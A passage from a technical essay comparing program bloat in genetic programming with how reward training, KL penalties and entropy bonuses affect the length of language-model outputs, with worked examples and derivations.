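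The tests show that damage from variation affects growth and that removals are riskier than additions. They do not rule out a further contribution from drift, because they do not show that growth would stop if both effects were absent. The results do count against the simplest version of the argument, in which growth depends only on the number of equally fit programs and not on the harm done by the operator.

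Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf simplified the problem in *Genetic Programming Bloat without Semantics* (2000) by evolving trees in six artificial search spaces where fitness depended on how a program was written and not on what it computed. They compared these with problems that contained explicitly useless code, and concluded that the counting explanation "remains viable". In 2002 they simplified the problem further by simulating genetic programming without representing any program code. They derived predictions from the counting argument and from protection, and both sets held in the simulation.

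The evidence is less evenly balanced between the two explanations than it may seem, because they share a premise. Padding creates many long versions of a good program and also makes a random change to any of them less likely to do harm. Evidence that inert code accumulates, or that longer programs have more equally fit neighbours, therefore cannot favour one explanation over the other. Langdon's experiment with length-neutral mutation is more informative because it removed the operator's tendency to sample large trees but kept competition.

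### Why growth slows down

If programs grow because short ones are easily damaged, growth should slow as programs become hard to damage. In the example with 20 working nodes, doubling a program's length from 40 to 80 raises the share of undamaged children from 50% to 75%, but doubling it from 4,000 to 8,000 raises the share only from 99.5% to 99.75%. The counting argument gives no comparable reason for growth to slow, because the number of solutions keeps rising exponentially.

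Growth does slow, at least on the six-multiplexor, where it stayed well below the square law that the polynomial runs approached. Langdon rejected the possibilities that the difference was due to chance or that the programs were too small for the law to apply. By generation 90, the average multiplexor program had more than 1,000 nodes, large enough for the law to be a good approximation.

The better explanation is the rise in tied tournaments, which left selection with few differences in fitness to act on. The share of tournaments in which all seven candidates were equally fit rose towards 100% in all ten runs, even though almost no two programs were identical. Fitness on the multiplexor is a whole number from 0 to 64, so programs tie easily. On the polynomial it is an average error, which can differ between programs by tiny amounts, so selection probably stayed active for longer.

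Langdon's later experiments ran the multiplexor problem for thousands of generations. In a typical run with 500 programs, generation 312 was the first in which every program had perfect fitness. After that, about a third of the generations contained only perfect programs, 28% had one imperfect program and 18% had two.

Even one imperfect program affects the average program size. Producing 500 children takes 1,000 tournaments of seven programs each, and a given program takes part in about 14 of them. The imperfect program loses to any perfect one it meets, and it is usually smaller than average. Over thousands of generations, this slight selection against small programs kept the average size rising. In generations with no imperfect programs, the average size was about as likely to fall as to rise.

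With selection switched off, average program size appeared to follow a random walk. If every program shrinks to a single node, crossover can only swap single nodes, so the population can never grow again. This is unlikely with selection on, because smaller programs are easier to damage, so selection starts to favour larger ones again before they all become tiny.

These two forces suggest a rough limit on program size. Suppose a population has M programs of L nodes each, and C of the nodes in each program are essential. A crossover hits essential code with probability C/L, so each generation has about MC/L damaged children. Once L exceeds MC, the expected number of damaged children falls below one per generation and the pressure to grow mostly disappears. For 500 programs with about 497 essential nodes each, the limit is around 250,000 nodes per program.

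Langdon tested this with ten runs of 100,000 generations, using populations of 50 to lower the limit to about 25,000 nodes. The median of the average program size was 42,507, reasonably close for such a simple estimate. But the limit is loose, and the largest program in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end, the average had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of that maximum.

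These falls in program size are strong evidence against the idea that the number of long solutions by itself makes programs grow. A multiplexor program with ten million nodes has an enormous number of longer versions that are equally fit, yet programs shrank once crossover stopped doing damage.

In some long runs, fitness keeps rising instead of reaching a plateau. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) describes evolving linear programs for up to 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic series of numbers. Programs reached as many as four million instructions, and runs typically found hundreds of fitness improvements in their later stages. When fitness is still rising so late in a run, some of the added code may be useful, and an explanation that assumes fitness has levelled off accounts for only part of the growth.

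### What counting needs from the search operator

The counting argument alone is enough to explain growth if the operator draws new code from the whole range of possible programs, as Langdon's unbiased mutation did. If the operator adds and removes code equally, growth also requires a mechanism that affects short and long programs differently. Protection, removal bias and crossover bias can each do this, but all three depend on the operator, and protection also requires a population in which sturdier programs can displace fragile ones.

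Program growth also depends on how programs are stored. In Cartesian genetic programming, a program is a network built from a fixed supply of nodes, and evolution can leave some of them unconnected. In *What Bloat?*, Miller (2001) found very weak bloat or none in such programs, depending on the version. Miller suggested that changes with no effect on fitness can make the connected part of a program smaller, the opposite of what the counting argument implies. Later experiments contradicted that explanation and also ruled out a bias in length as the reason for the lack of bloat.

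## Counting outputs or weighing them by probability

A language model doesn't draw from all possible outputs equally, so counting them isn't enough, even though the model writes each output from scratch, as Langdon's unbiased mutation does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that a trained model would never produce in practice.

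### Why the number of outputs cancels out

We can use a model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, to estimate how many different outputs it actually produces. An entropy of 0.3 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms) is equivalent to choosing among e^0.3, or about 1.35, equally likely tokens. Over 100 tokens the entropy adds up to 30 nats, so the model in effect chooses from about e^30, or ten trillion, typical outputs, each with a probability of about e^−30.

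There are about e^60 typical outputs of 200 tokens, ten trillion times as many as the e^30 or so of 100 tokens. But each has a probability of about e^−60, which makes it ten trillion times less likely than a typical 100-token output. The two factors cancel, so the greater number of long outputs doesn't make the model any more likely to write a long one.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call this effective number of choices per token the branching factor. They found that alignment tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on. The number of typical outputs therefore differs greatly between models and doesn't grow at a constant rate with length. The cancellation still holds, because a model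 with fewer typical outputs gives each of them more probability.

These figures are approximate. The textbook theorem behind them assumes a source of text whose statistics stay the same, and *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that language models violate its conditions, partly because a text cannot resume once it has ended. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves a version that does apply to them. In a long output, the log-probability per token comes close to minus the average entropy along that output. Small errors per token still add up. An error of 0.01 nats per token changes the probability of a 1,000-token output by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

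The conclusion doesn't depend on the approximation. Let p0(L) be the probability that the starting model writes an output of length L. This is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs of that length, and it adds up to 1 over all lengths. The model's end-token probabilities determine p0(L), regardless of how many texts of that length are possible.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

So far this only describes the starting model. To see what reward training does to length, we can work out which policy maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. Take a single prompt, and let π0(y) be the starting model's probability of writing output y, π(y) the policy's probability and r(y) the reward. The objective is

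Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)],

where both sums run over all outputs. The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1, which brings in a constant λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π0(y)] + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

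π(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from a reward model or from an automatic checker.

If two outputs earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both by the same factor, so their relative probability doesn't change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this kind of comparison to explain why reward training reduces the variety of outputs. They also point out that weakening the penalty doesn't make rare correct outputs more likely relative to common ones, because the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every β.

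Weighting outputs by probability removes the advantage that padding gives long programs in the counting argument. Suppose the starting model writes a certain short correct answer with probability 0.01, and a million padded versions of it, also correct, with a combined probability of 0.001. After training, the short answer is still ten times as probable as all the padded versions together.

To find the effect on length, add up the new probabilities of all outputs of length L. With a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, a fraction q(L) of the starting probability at that length gets multiplied by exp(1/β), and the rest by exp(0) = 1. The new weight of length L is therefore

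p0(L) × [1 − q(L) + q(L) exp(1/β)].

Dividing these weights by their total gives the new length distribution. If q(L) is the same at every length, the expression in square brackets is too, so it cancels out. Training may then make the model far more accurate without changing the length distribution.

*Digital Ecosystems* (2009), a thesis on evolving sequences of software agents, explains that the same premise leads to bloat in evolutionary search because mutation produces more long sequences than short ones. But in a language model, p0(L) already accounts for the number of outputs of length L, and if q(L) is constant, training does not favour any length.

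We have to apply the formula to one prompt at a time. Hard problems tend to produce both longer outputs and more failures, so long outputs may be correct less often across a mixed set of problems even if length makes no difference on any single problem. If q(L) is constant on each prompt, the formula predicts no change on any of them, whatever the pooled figures are.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's outputs for some prompt are 100, 200 or 400 tokens long, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the mean length is 190 tokens. The table gives the mean length after training for three patterns of q(L), with a strong penalty and with a penalty close to zero.

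| q(L) at 100, 200 and 400 tokens | Mean length at β = 1 | Mean length as β tends to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 190 | 190 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 200 | 222 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 180 | 164 |

As β tends to 0, the weight of each length becomes proportional to p0(L) × q(L). In the second row, the weights are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, and the mean is (10 + 18 + 32)/0.27 = 222. In the third row, they are 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04, and the mean is 164. The number of possible texts at each length is the same in all three rows, so it can't cause the differences.

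With a very weak penalty, the best policy writes only correct outputs, in the same proportions as the starting model wrote them. The 222-token mean is therefore the average length of the starting model's correct outputs. A stronger penalty gives a mean between 222 and the original 190.

This limit holds even if training repeatedly replaces the reference model with the latest policy, as in *Ring-Zero*. If training reaches the best policy for β and then restarts with that policy as the reference, the factor exp(r/β) applies twice. This is the same as halving β, so the mean still can't exceed 222.

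A KL-penalised objective can still greatly increase the mean output length of a model that rarely writes at length, provided that its few long outputs succeed much more often. Suppose 99% of outputs are 500 tokens long and correct 0.1% of the time, while 1% are 5,000 tokens long and correct half the time. The mean length starts at 545 tokens. As β tends to 0, the long outputs' share rises to about 83%, and the mean rises to almost 4,260 tokens.

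Scores from a reward model can also lengthen outputs in a way that a 0/1 reward can't. With graded scores, each length gains in proportion to the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs of that length, and this average depends on how much the scores vary. Suppose all short outputs score 0, while long ones score +1 or −1 equally often. Both average 0, but at β = 1 the long outputs gain a factor of (e + 1/e)/2, about 1.54, because exp(r/β) rises more for a score of +1 than it falls for a score of −1. Length can then increase because scores vary more among long outputs, and the number of long outputs again plays no part.

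### The covariance of length and reward

The optimum shows where training should end up, but developers usually stop well before that. To follow length during training, consider an idealised update in which the probability of each output changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − r̄],

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Outputs that score above average become more probable, in proportion to their current probability. The average length is the sum of π(y) × L(y), so it changes at the rate

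Σ π(y) [r(y) − r̄] L(y) = average of (r × L) − r̄ × L̄ = Cov(L, r).

The average length therefore rises when longer outputs tend to get higher rewards, and falls when they tend to get lower ones. With a 0/1 reward and a success probability of p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average length between correct and incorrect outputs. In the second row of the table, correct outputs average 222 tokens and incorrect ones 178, so the initial rate is 0.27 × 0.73 × 44, or 8.7 tokens per unit of training time, compared with −8.7 in the third row.

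The covariance rule describes the same process as the KL-penalised optimum. Under the idealised update, the policy at time t is exactly the best policy for a KL penalty of β = 1/t. Training without a KL penalty therefore passes through the best policies for weaker and weaker penalties, and output length rises from 190 tokens at the start to 200 at time 1 and eventually to 222.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, arrive at the same condition for GRPO by another route. They treat each ordinary token as a decision to continue and the end token as a decision to stop. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so they add up the advantages of all the decisions to continue and subtract those of the decisions to stop. For a group of N outputs, the total is

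N × σ × (average length of correct outputs − average length of incorrect outputs),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of 12 outputs are correct and the correct ones are on average 50 tokens longer, the total is 12 × 0.5 × 50 = 300, which favours longer outputs. This method gives the middle of a word as much weight as the end of a finished answer, where stopping is a realistic option, so the sign of the total is more informative than its size. The sign isn't always positive, either. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect outputs tended to be longer than correct ones when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

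### Price's equation for language models

The covariance rule is a special case of Price's equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for reward training by treating each prompt-output pair as a member of a population. The number of children is replaced by w, the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of w is 1, and the selection term is Cov(w, L). Under a small idealised update of size η, w is 1 + η(r − r̄), so the selection term equals η × Cov(L, r).

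The transmission term is zero because an update changes only how probable each output is, and a given output's length stays the same. Langdon's unbiased mutation could lengthen programs through this term even without selection, but language-model training has no corresponding step.

Soubki and colleagues tested Price's equation on traits other than length. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change on average, on a scale where 1 means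 following every wrong suggestion.

The habit of following suggestions spread because it tended to occur with correct answers, although the reward did not depend on it. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". Length could spread the same way. If a model's careful answers happen to be wordy, wordiness will increase along with care, even if the extra words contribute nothing.

In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that started out uncorrelated with reward stayed close to their original levels overall. If q(L) is constant, length should also stay close to its original level.

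However, these results don't show that the covariance with *reward* predicts length accurately. Soubki and colleagues calculated w from the model's actual probabilities before and after each update, and with those values Price's equation is true by definition. Predicting w from the reward requires the idealised update, and there is some evidence that real updates differ from it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives a similar rule for entropy, which should fall when the most probable outputs also have the highest advantage. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured changes in entropy and covariances of this kind. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) than the one used in practice. The length rule may have the same weakness.

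### When equally good outputs compete

Another idealised update treats equally good outputs less evenly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that has a separate adjustable score for each possible outcome and follows the plain gradient of the expected reward. If outcomes i and j have probabilities p_i and p_j and advantages a_i and a_j, then log(p_i/p_j) changes at the rate

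p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

When two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more probable one pulls ahead.

If we treat each complete output as an outcome, weighting by probability works against padding. Suppose a short correct answer has a probability of 0.1, a thousand padded versions of it have 0.0001 each, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.8. The padded versions together start out as likely as the short answer. The average reward is 0.2, so every correct output has an advantage of 0.8. The short answer gains on each padded version at a rate of about 0.08, because the padded versions divide their probability among a thousand outputs.

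Language models don't have a separate score for each output, though. They choose one token at a time, and this removes the effect in the simplest case. Suppose a model has just written a correct answer, and it now either stops, with probability h, or adds some padding. Both choices lead to the same advantage A. The plain gradient raises the score for stopping by A(1 − h) if the model stops and lowers it by Ah if the model continues. The expected change is

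h × A(1 − h) − (1 − h) × Ah = 0,

so training on average pushes the model neither towards padding nor away from it. Individual updates still vary with what the model happens to sample, much as program sizes wandered up and down in Langdon's populations when every program had the same fitness. The calculation also assumes that training can adjust the stopping probability at this one point without affecting any others. In a real network, the same weights determine the stopping probability everywhere, so what the model learns in one place can change when it stops in another.

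### How unlikely are long outputs?

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that language models are strongly biased against long outputs. To write exactly L tokens, a model must avoid the end token L − 1 times and then produce it. If the end token has a probability of at least ε at every step, the probability of length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1). This bound shrinks exponentially with length, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues call the resulting difficulty of reaching long chains of reasoning the "Shallow Exploration Trap".

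The proof is correct, but the bound is very loose. ε has to be a lower bound at *every* step, including the middle of a word, where the end token's probability is tiny. If ε is 10^−6, the bound at 10,000 tokens is 0.999999^9,999, or about 0.99, which allows a model to write exactly 10,000 tokens 99% of the time. The bound doesn't fall to 0.37 until about a million tokens. If ε were 0.001, the bound at 10,000 tokens would be about 0.00005, but the proof doesn't show that ε is anywhere near that large.

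So the result shows that extremely long outputs are improbable, however many long texts are possible, as long as ε stays fixed. It does not show that long outputs are rare at the lengths that matter in training, or predict how their probability will change, which depends on q(L).

Rarity also matters because training can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. In the example with outputs of 500 and 5,000 tokens, the long ones make up 1% of samples, so a group of eight has about an 8% chance of including at least one. If they made up 0.01%, the chance would be below 0.1%. The KL-penalised optimum accounts for every output, however improbable, so when long outputs are rare it may overstate how much a real run will increase length.

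Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems without a KL penalty or entropy bonus, using eight outputs per prompt and a maximum of 8,192 tokens. With GRPO, output length and accuracy both levelled off. With GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that compares the probabilities of whole outputs under the old and new policies, length kept growing slowly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that GSPO has its own marked length bias, so we can't attribute this growth to the reward alone.

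Wang and colleagues counted the distinct ten-token sequences in each output to see what filled the added length. The count rose more slowly than length because a growing share of the text was repetition. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 30.2% before training to 43.6% with GRPO and 49.4% with GSPO.

The repetitive filler in Wang and colleagues' runs is evidence against a simple count of outputs. Repetitive texts are a tiny minority of all long texts, because each token in a repeated phrase has to match the earlier one. If the policy drifted towards the most numerous kind of long output, the filler should have been varied, just as evolved trees in genetic programming came to resemble typical trees of their size. The filler more likely reflects continuations to which the model already assigns high probability. The garbled endings in *Ring-Zero* are closer to what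 we would expect if every output counted equally, although they have other possible causes.

Wang and colleagues then changed the reward to deduct points from wrong answers shorter than a target length. Outputs became much longer, but the share of distinct sequences fell sharply. Penalising only repetition kept the text varied but short. With both changes, outputs grew and average accuracy with GSPO reached 53.8%. A direct incentive for length therefore produced much more growth than the ordinary reward, although the number of possible outputs was the same.

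### The form of the argument that survives

The counting argument can still hold for language models if it is restated as a claim about proportions. For a given prompt, correct outputs must make up a larger share of the longer outputs that the model is likely to write than of the shorter ones. The share doesn't have to rise at every length, as long as the covariance of length and reward is positive overall.

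When we weigh outputs by their probability, the share of good ones has to rise with length. This is a much stronger requirement than the original one, which allowed the share to fall steeply. With 0.3 nats of entropy per token, the number of typical outputs grows by about 35% per token, so the number of correct ones has to grow faster than that. If it grows at the same rate, there are about ten trillion times as many correct outputs at 200 tokens as at 100, but training still leaves the length distribution unchanged.

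The share might plausibly rise with length because longer outputs have room for more attempts at a problem. Suppose each attempt takes 100 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the model always identifies a correct result. Then q(L) is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.36 with two and 0.59 with four. With the starting lengths from the worked example, the mean length rises from 190 to 242 tokens as β tends to 0.

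This is still a kind of counting argument, because more attempts provide more ways to succeed. But it predicts that longer outputs will be more accurate, whereas bloat is growth without a matching gain. Padding, the main source of long solutions in genetic programming, doesn't raise q(L) by itself. Padding could still increase by hitchhiking, if the outputs with the most attempts also contain the most repetition. Accuracy and repetition rose together in Wang and colleagues' runs, which is consistent with this.

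Whether the share must rise also depends on which distribution the penalty compares the policy with. A KL penalty towards the starting model preserves that model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that an entropy bonus corresponds to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, which gives every output the same weight, so the number of outputs matters again.

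## When an entropy bonus makes the number of outputs matter

If training rewards the policy for the entropy of its whole outputs and has no KL penalty towards the starting model, the number of outputs at each length has its full effect, as in the original argument.

### Why the counts return

For a single prompt, the objective is now

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log π(y),

where τ is the strength of the bonus. The same steps that gave the KL-penalised optimum now give

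π(y) = exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

The starting probability π0(y) no longer appears. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) notes that τ acts as a temperature, so raising it makes the rewards matter less and spreads the policy's probability more evenly.

For example, if an alphabet has ten symbols and every text of one to five symbols earns the same reward, all 111,110 texts are equally probable.

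| Length | Number of texts | Probability of this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.009% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 90% |

The mean length is 4.89, close to the maximum, although the reward does not depend on length. This policy stops after its first symbol once in 11,111 times, because 11,110 longer texts begin with the same symbol.

A penalty of c per token would multiply the weight of each output of length L by exp(−cL/τ). Their total weight would be proportional to 10^L × exp(−cL/τ), which is the same at every length if c = τ log 10, or about 2.3τ. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the penalty that cancels the effect is τ log V per token, or about 11.5τ when V is 100,000.

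If only some outputs are correct, longer correct outputs are more probable in total as long as s(L), the share of texts of length L that are correct, falls by a factor of less than V with each added token. This very weak condition comes from the original counting argument, and it is the correct condition here.

However, the number of wrong outputs matters too. If a correct output earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy under an entropy bonus with coefficient τ makes each correct output exp(1/τ) times as probable as each wrong one. At τ = 0.001, that factor is about 10^434. But suppose a 1,000-token text is correct only if it has particular tokens in 100 positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000, only one text in 10^500 is correct, so the best policy almost always writes a wrong answer.

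Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound on this loss. If outputs have a fixed length H and N of them are optimal, the bonus can cost the policy up to

τ × H × log(V / N^(1/H))

in expected reward. This simplifies to τ log(1/s), where s is the share of outputs that are optimal. In the example above it comes to 1.15, more than the whole reward for a correct answer. Shen also ran a small artificial test with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when there were very few.

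A related effect is well known in work on generative flow networks, which build objects such as molecules step by step. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus samples each object in proportion to its reward times the number of paths that lead to it. Longer sequences usually have exponentially more paths, so this method samples them far too often. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) explains that the method agrees with generative flow networks if each object has only one path. Text written from left to right meets this condition, so no single text gets extra weight. But if we treat the final answer as the object, every text that reaches it is a path, and most of those texts are long.

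### Combining the bonus with a KL penalty

Training can also use both terms. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to

π0(y)^(β/(β+τ)) × exp(r(y)/(β+τ)).

The exponent on π0(y) is 1 when there is no entropy bonus, and the number of outputs cancels out. With a bonus but no KL penalty, the exponent is 0 and every text counts equally, regardless of its probability under π0.

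In between, the cancellation is partial. If β and τ are equal, the exponent is 1/2. In the earlier example with 0.3 nats per token, there are about e^30 typical outputs of 100 tokens. Each now has a weight of e^−15 instead of e^−30, so their total weight is e^15. For 200 tokens, the total is e^30. An extra 100 tokens therefore multiplies the total weight by at least e^15, or about three million, even if the longer outputs are no better.

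### Paying for extra tokens

The entropy of a whole output is the sum of the entropies at each of its tokens, averaged over the outputs the policy writes. A bonus on this sum therefore rewards extra tokens. If the bonus has weight τ = 0.001 and each token has 0.3 nats of entropy, 1,000 extra tokens add 0.3 to the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. Writing those tokens would raise the policy's expected reward even if it cut the chance of a correct answer by 29 percentage points.

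An entropy bonus averaged over tokens does not directly reward length. If a 500-token output averages 0.3 nats per token and the policy adds 1,000 more tokens at 0.3 nats each, the bonus stays the same. It rises only if the new tokens are less predictable than the old ones, and repetitive filler lowers it. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an averaged bonus to train models on tasks that take more than 30 turns. It averages first over the tokens in each turn, then over turns and finally over outputs, so neither longer turns nor more turns directly increase the bonus.

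A KL penalty is also a sum over tokens, but tokens add to it only where the policy has moved away from the starting model. If the policy has moved by 0.02 nats per token, 1,000 extra tokens increase the penalty by 0.02 at β = 0.001.

Published formulas don't always show which kind of bonus a run used. The earlier version of *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard bonus as a sum over tokens, but the later conference version gives it as an average. The earlier version also explains that the code averages the main training loss over all the tokens in a batch.

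### Whether stopping forfeits later entropy

Even a summed bonus rewards a decision to continue only if the update credits that decision with the entropy of later tokens. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this an entropy reward and contrast it with an entropy cost, which makes the policy less certain at each step but doesn't account for later steps.

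They tested the difference on a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 reward per step and finishes when it reaches the other end. Its training method, soft actor-critic, normally treats entropy as a reward. This entropy bonus was initially worth about 0.14 per step, so the agent earned about 0.09 overall for each step and would stop earning it by finishing. With a fixed bonus strength, the agent made hardly any progress towards finishing within the 50 steps allowed.

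The agent learned the task when Yu and colleagues removed entropy from the reward and kept only the one-step penalty. It also learned when they subtracted the running average of the entropy reward, a correction much like the per-token penalty above. All three methods did about equally well in a version of the chain with no end, so the problem came from episodes being able to end.

A simulated walking robot learned to do the splits and stay there without moving forward. Most episodes therefore ran to the limit of 1,600 steps, which let the robot keep collecting entropy rewards.

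These experiments are good evidence that an entropy reward can discourage stopping. The entropy of a continuous action, such as how far to move a joint, can be negative, and the reward then encourages finishing early. Entropy over tokens is never negative, so the reward's direct effect on a language model can only favour longer outputs.

But language-model training probably uses the one-step version of the bonus more often. The standard bonus that Cheng and colleagues describe changes the entropy only at positions the policy has already reached. Shen's comparison runs use a bonus from older reinforcement learning methods, and Yu and colleagues class that bonus as one-step too.

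A one-step bonus can still lengthen outputs, by making the model less decisive about stopping. If the end token has probability p at a position where the entropy is H, the bonus changes the token's score at a rate of

−τ × p × (log p + H).

Suppose that after a finished answer the model stops with probability 0.95 and divides the rest equally among five other tokens. The entropy is 0.28 nats, and the bonus lowers the end token's score at a rate of 0.22τ. In the middle of a sentence, where the end token might have a probability of one in a million, the bonus raises its score at a rate of only about 0.00001τ. Overall, the bonus should make stopping less likely.

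If the entropy bonus is too strong, vocabulary size can affect output length. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, found that on average fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus raises the probability of the others, and in one of their runs, a bonus of strength 0.05 made the policy nearly uniform. A uniform policy would choose the end token about once in 152,064 tokens, so about 97% of its outputs would reach a limit of 4,096 tokens. These outputs would be gibberish, and they would be long because every token except one continues the text.

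### Entropy and length in language models

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) found in *PEAR* that reasoning models with higher average entropy per token tend to write longer outputs, across several model families and four mathematics benchmarks. Entropy was also higher in the models' working than in their final answers. This correlation doesn't show which causes which, since hard problems could raise both. However, they also ran an experiment in which they reduced the reward for a correct answer when the working had high average entropy compared with the final answer.

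For Qwen3-4B, average output length fell 59%, from 8,614 tokens to 3,498, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.5%. Ordinary GRPO training also shortened outputs, but only by 12%, so most of the reduction came from the entropy penalty. The penalty was averaged over tokens, so it did not penalise length directly. It more likely shortened outputs by discouraging the model from starting new lines of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues found higher entropy at words such as "however" and in sentences where a model checks its work.

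Shen's runs give more direct evidence about entropy bonuses. Shen trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the bonuses made their outputs slightly longer in the middle and later parts of training. Shen suggests that less certain models tend to keep writing.

Shen also tested a modified bonus that ignores the least probable third of the vocabulary. When the bonus had a constant strength, entropy and length rose sharply together, and the outputs filled with repeated reasoning that did not improve scores. When the strength adjusted automatically to keep entropy within a range, outputs were shorter and about equally accurate. Entropy affects length here, but this could happen even if the number of good outputs didn't matter.

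Cheng and colleagues used entropy differently, adding a term to each sampled token's advantage that was larger where the model had been more uncertain. They capped the term at half the size of the original advantage. In ordinary GRPO training, output length dipped slightly after step 1,000, but with the extra term it kept rising, and the rate of repetition did not increase. In one example, the GRPO model gave a wrong answer in 725 tokens, while the model trained with the extra term gave the right answer in 3,023.

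Yet by step 2,000, entropy per token was lower with the extra term (0.17 nats) than without it (0.34 nats). The method reinforces whichever token the model chose at an uncertain point, so the model becomes more confident there. If many of those tokens open new stretches of reasoning, outputs will grow while entropy falls. With an ordinary entropy bonus, entropy rose and then spiked after step 1,500, but outputs were shorter than with Cheng and colleagues' method. Growth in this experiment therefore did not depend on spreading probability over more texts.

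Length can even increase when training rewards *low* entropy. Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, compared a model trained to minimise entropy with one trained for accuracy. The low-entropy model wrote more on Countdown, a number puzzle (3,123 tokens versus 2,283), and on GPQA's science questions (6,142 versus 5,172). On a mathematics benchmark, the two models wrote about the same amount.

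*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a run with a reward based on token-level entropy in which outputs grew to about 8,174 tokens while entropy fell to about 0.007. Averaging may explain this. If a 500-token output averages 0.3 nats per token, adding 7,500 completely predictable tokens cuts the average to about 0.02, so a reward for low average entropy can favour endless repetition. In other runs, adding a KL penalty made the outputs become very short without improving final accuracy.

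None of these experiments compares a summed entropy reward with an averaged one while keeping everything else the same. That would be the most direct test of whether rewarding whole-output entropy makes language models shift towards long outputs because there are more of them.

### How often training uses such a bonus

Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning for robots and games, but Shen notes that the main algorithms for language models leave them out. One reason is that the bonuses are hard to tune. *Magistral* (2025), an account of reward training at the French company Mistral, describes two training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus strength. Entropy fell when the model trained on mathematics alone and rose sharply when it trained on mathematics and code.

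The developers preferred to raise the upper clipping bound, which limits how much an update can increase a token's probability. This lets rare tokens gain more probability per update without rewarding entropy directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reward training, reports that no constant bonus kept entropy in a healthy range. The pressure towards certainty changes during training, so a bonus that works early on can later be too weak or too strong.

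Many recipes also omit the KL penalty, but this alone doesn't bring the counts back, because training still begins from the starting model's probabilities.

Entropy usually falls during reward training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* attributes the decline mainly to tokens with positive advantages. But in some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs with a higher upper clipping bound, entropy rose uncontrollably without an entropy bonus.

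Any reward for length from an entropy bonus also shrinks as entropy falls. If entropy drops from 0.3 to 0.03 nats per token, a summed bonus with τ = 0.001 adds only 0.03 to the reward for 1,000 extra tokens, down from 0.3. Most current training therefore either has no entropy bonus that directly rewards length or has one that rewards it less as the model becomes more certain.

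## Whether longer outputs are rewarded more often

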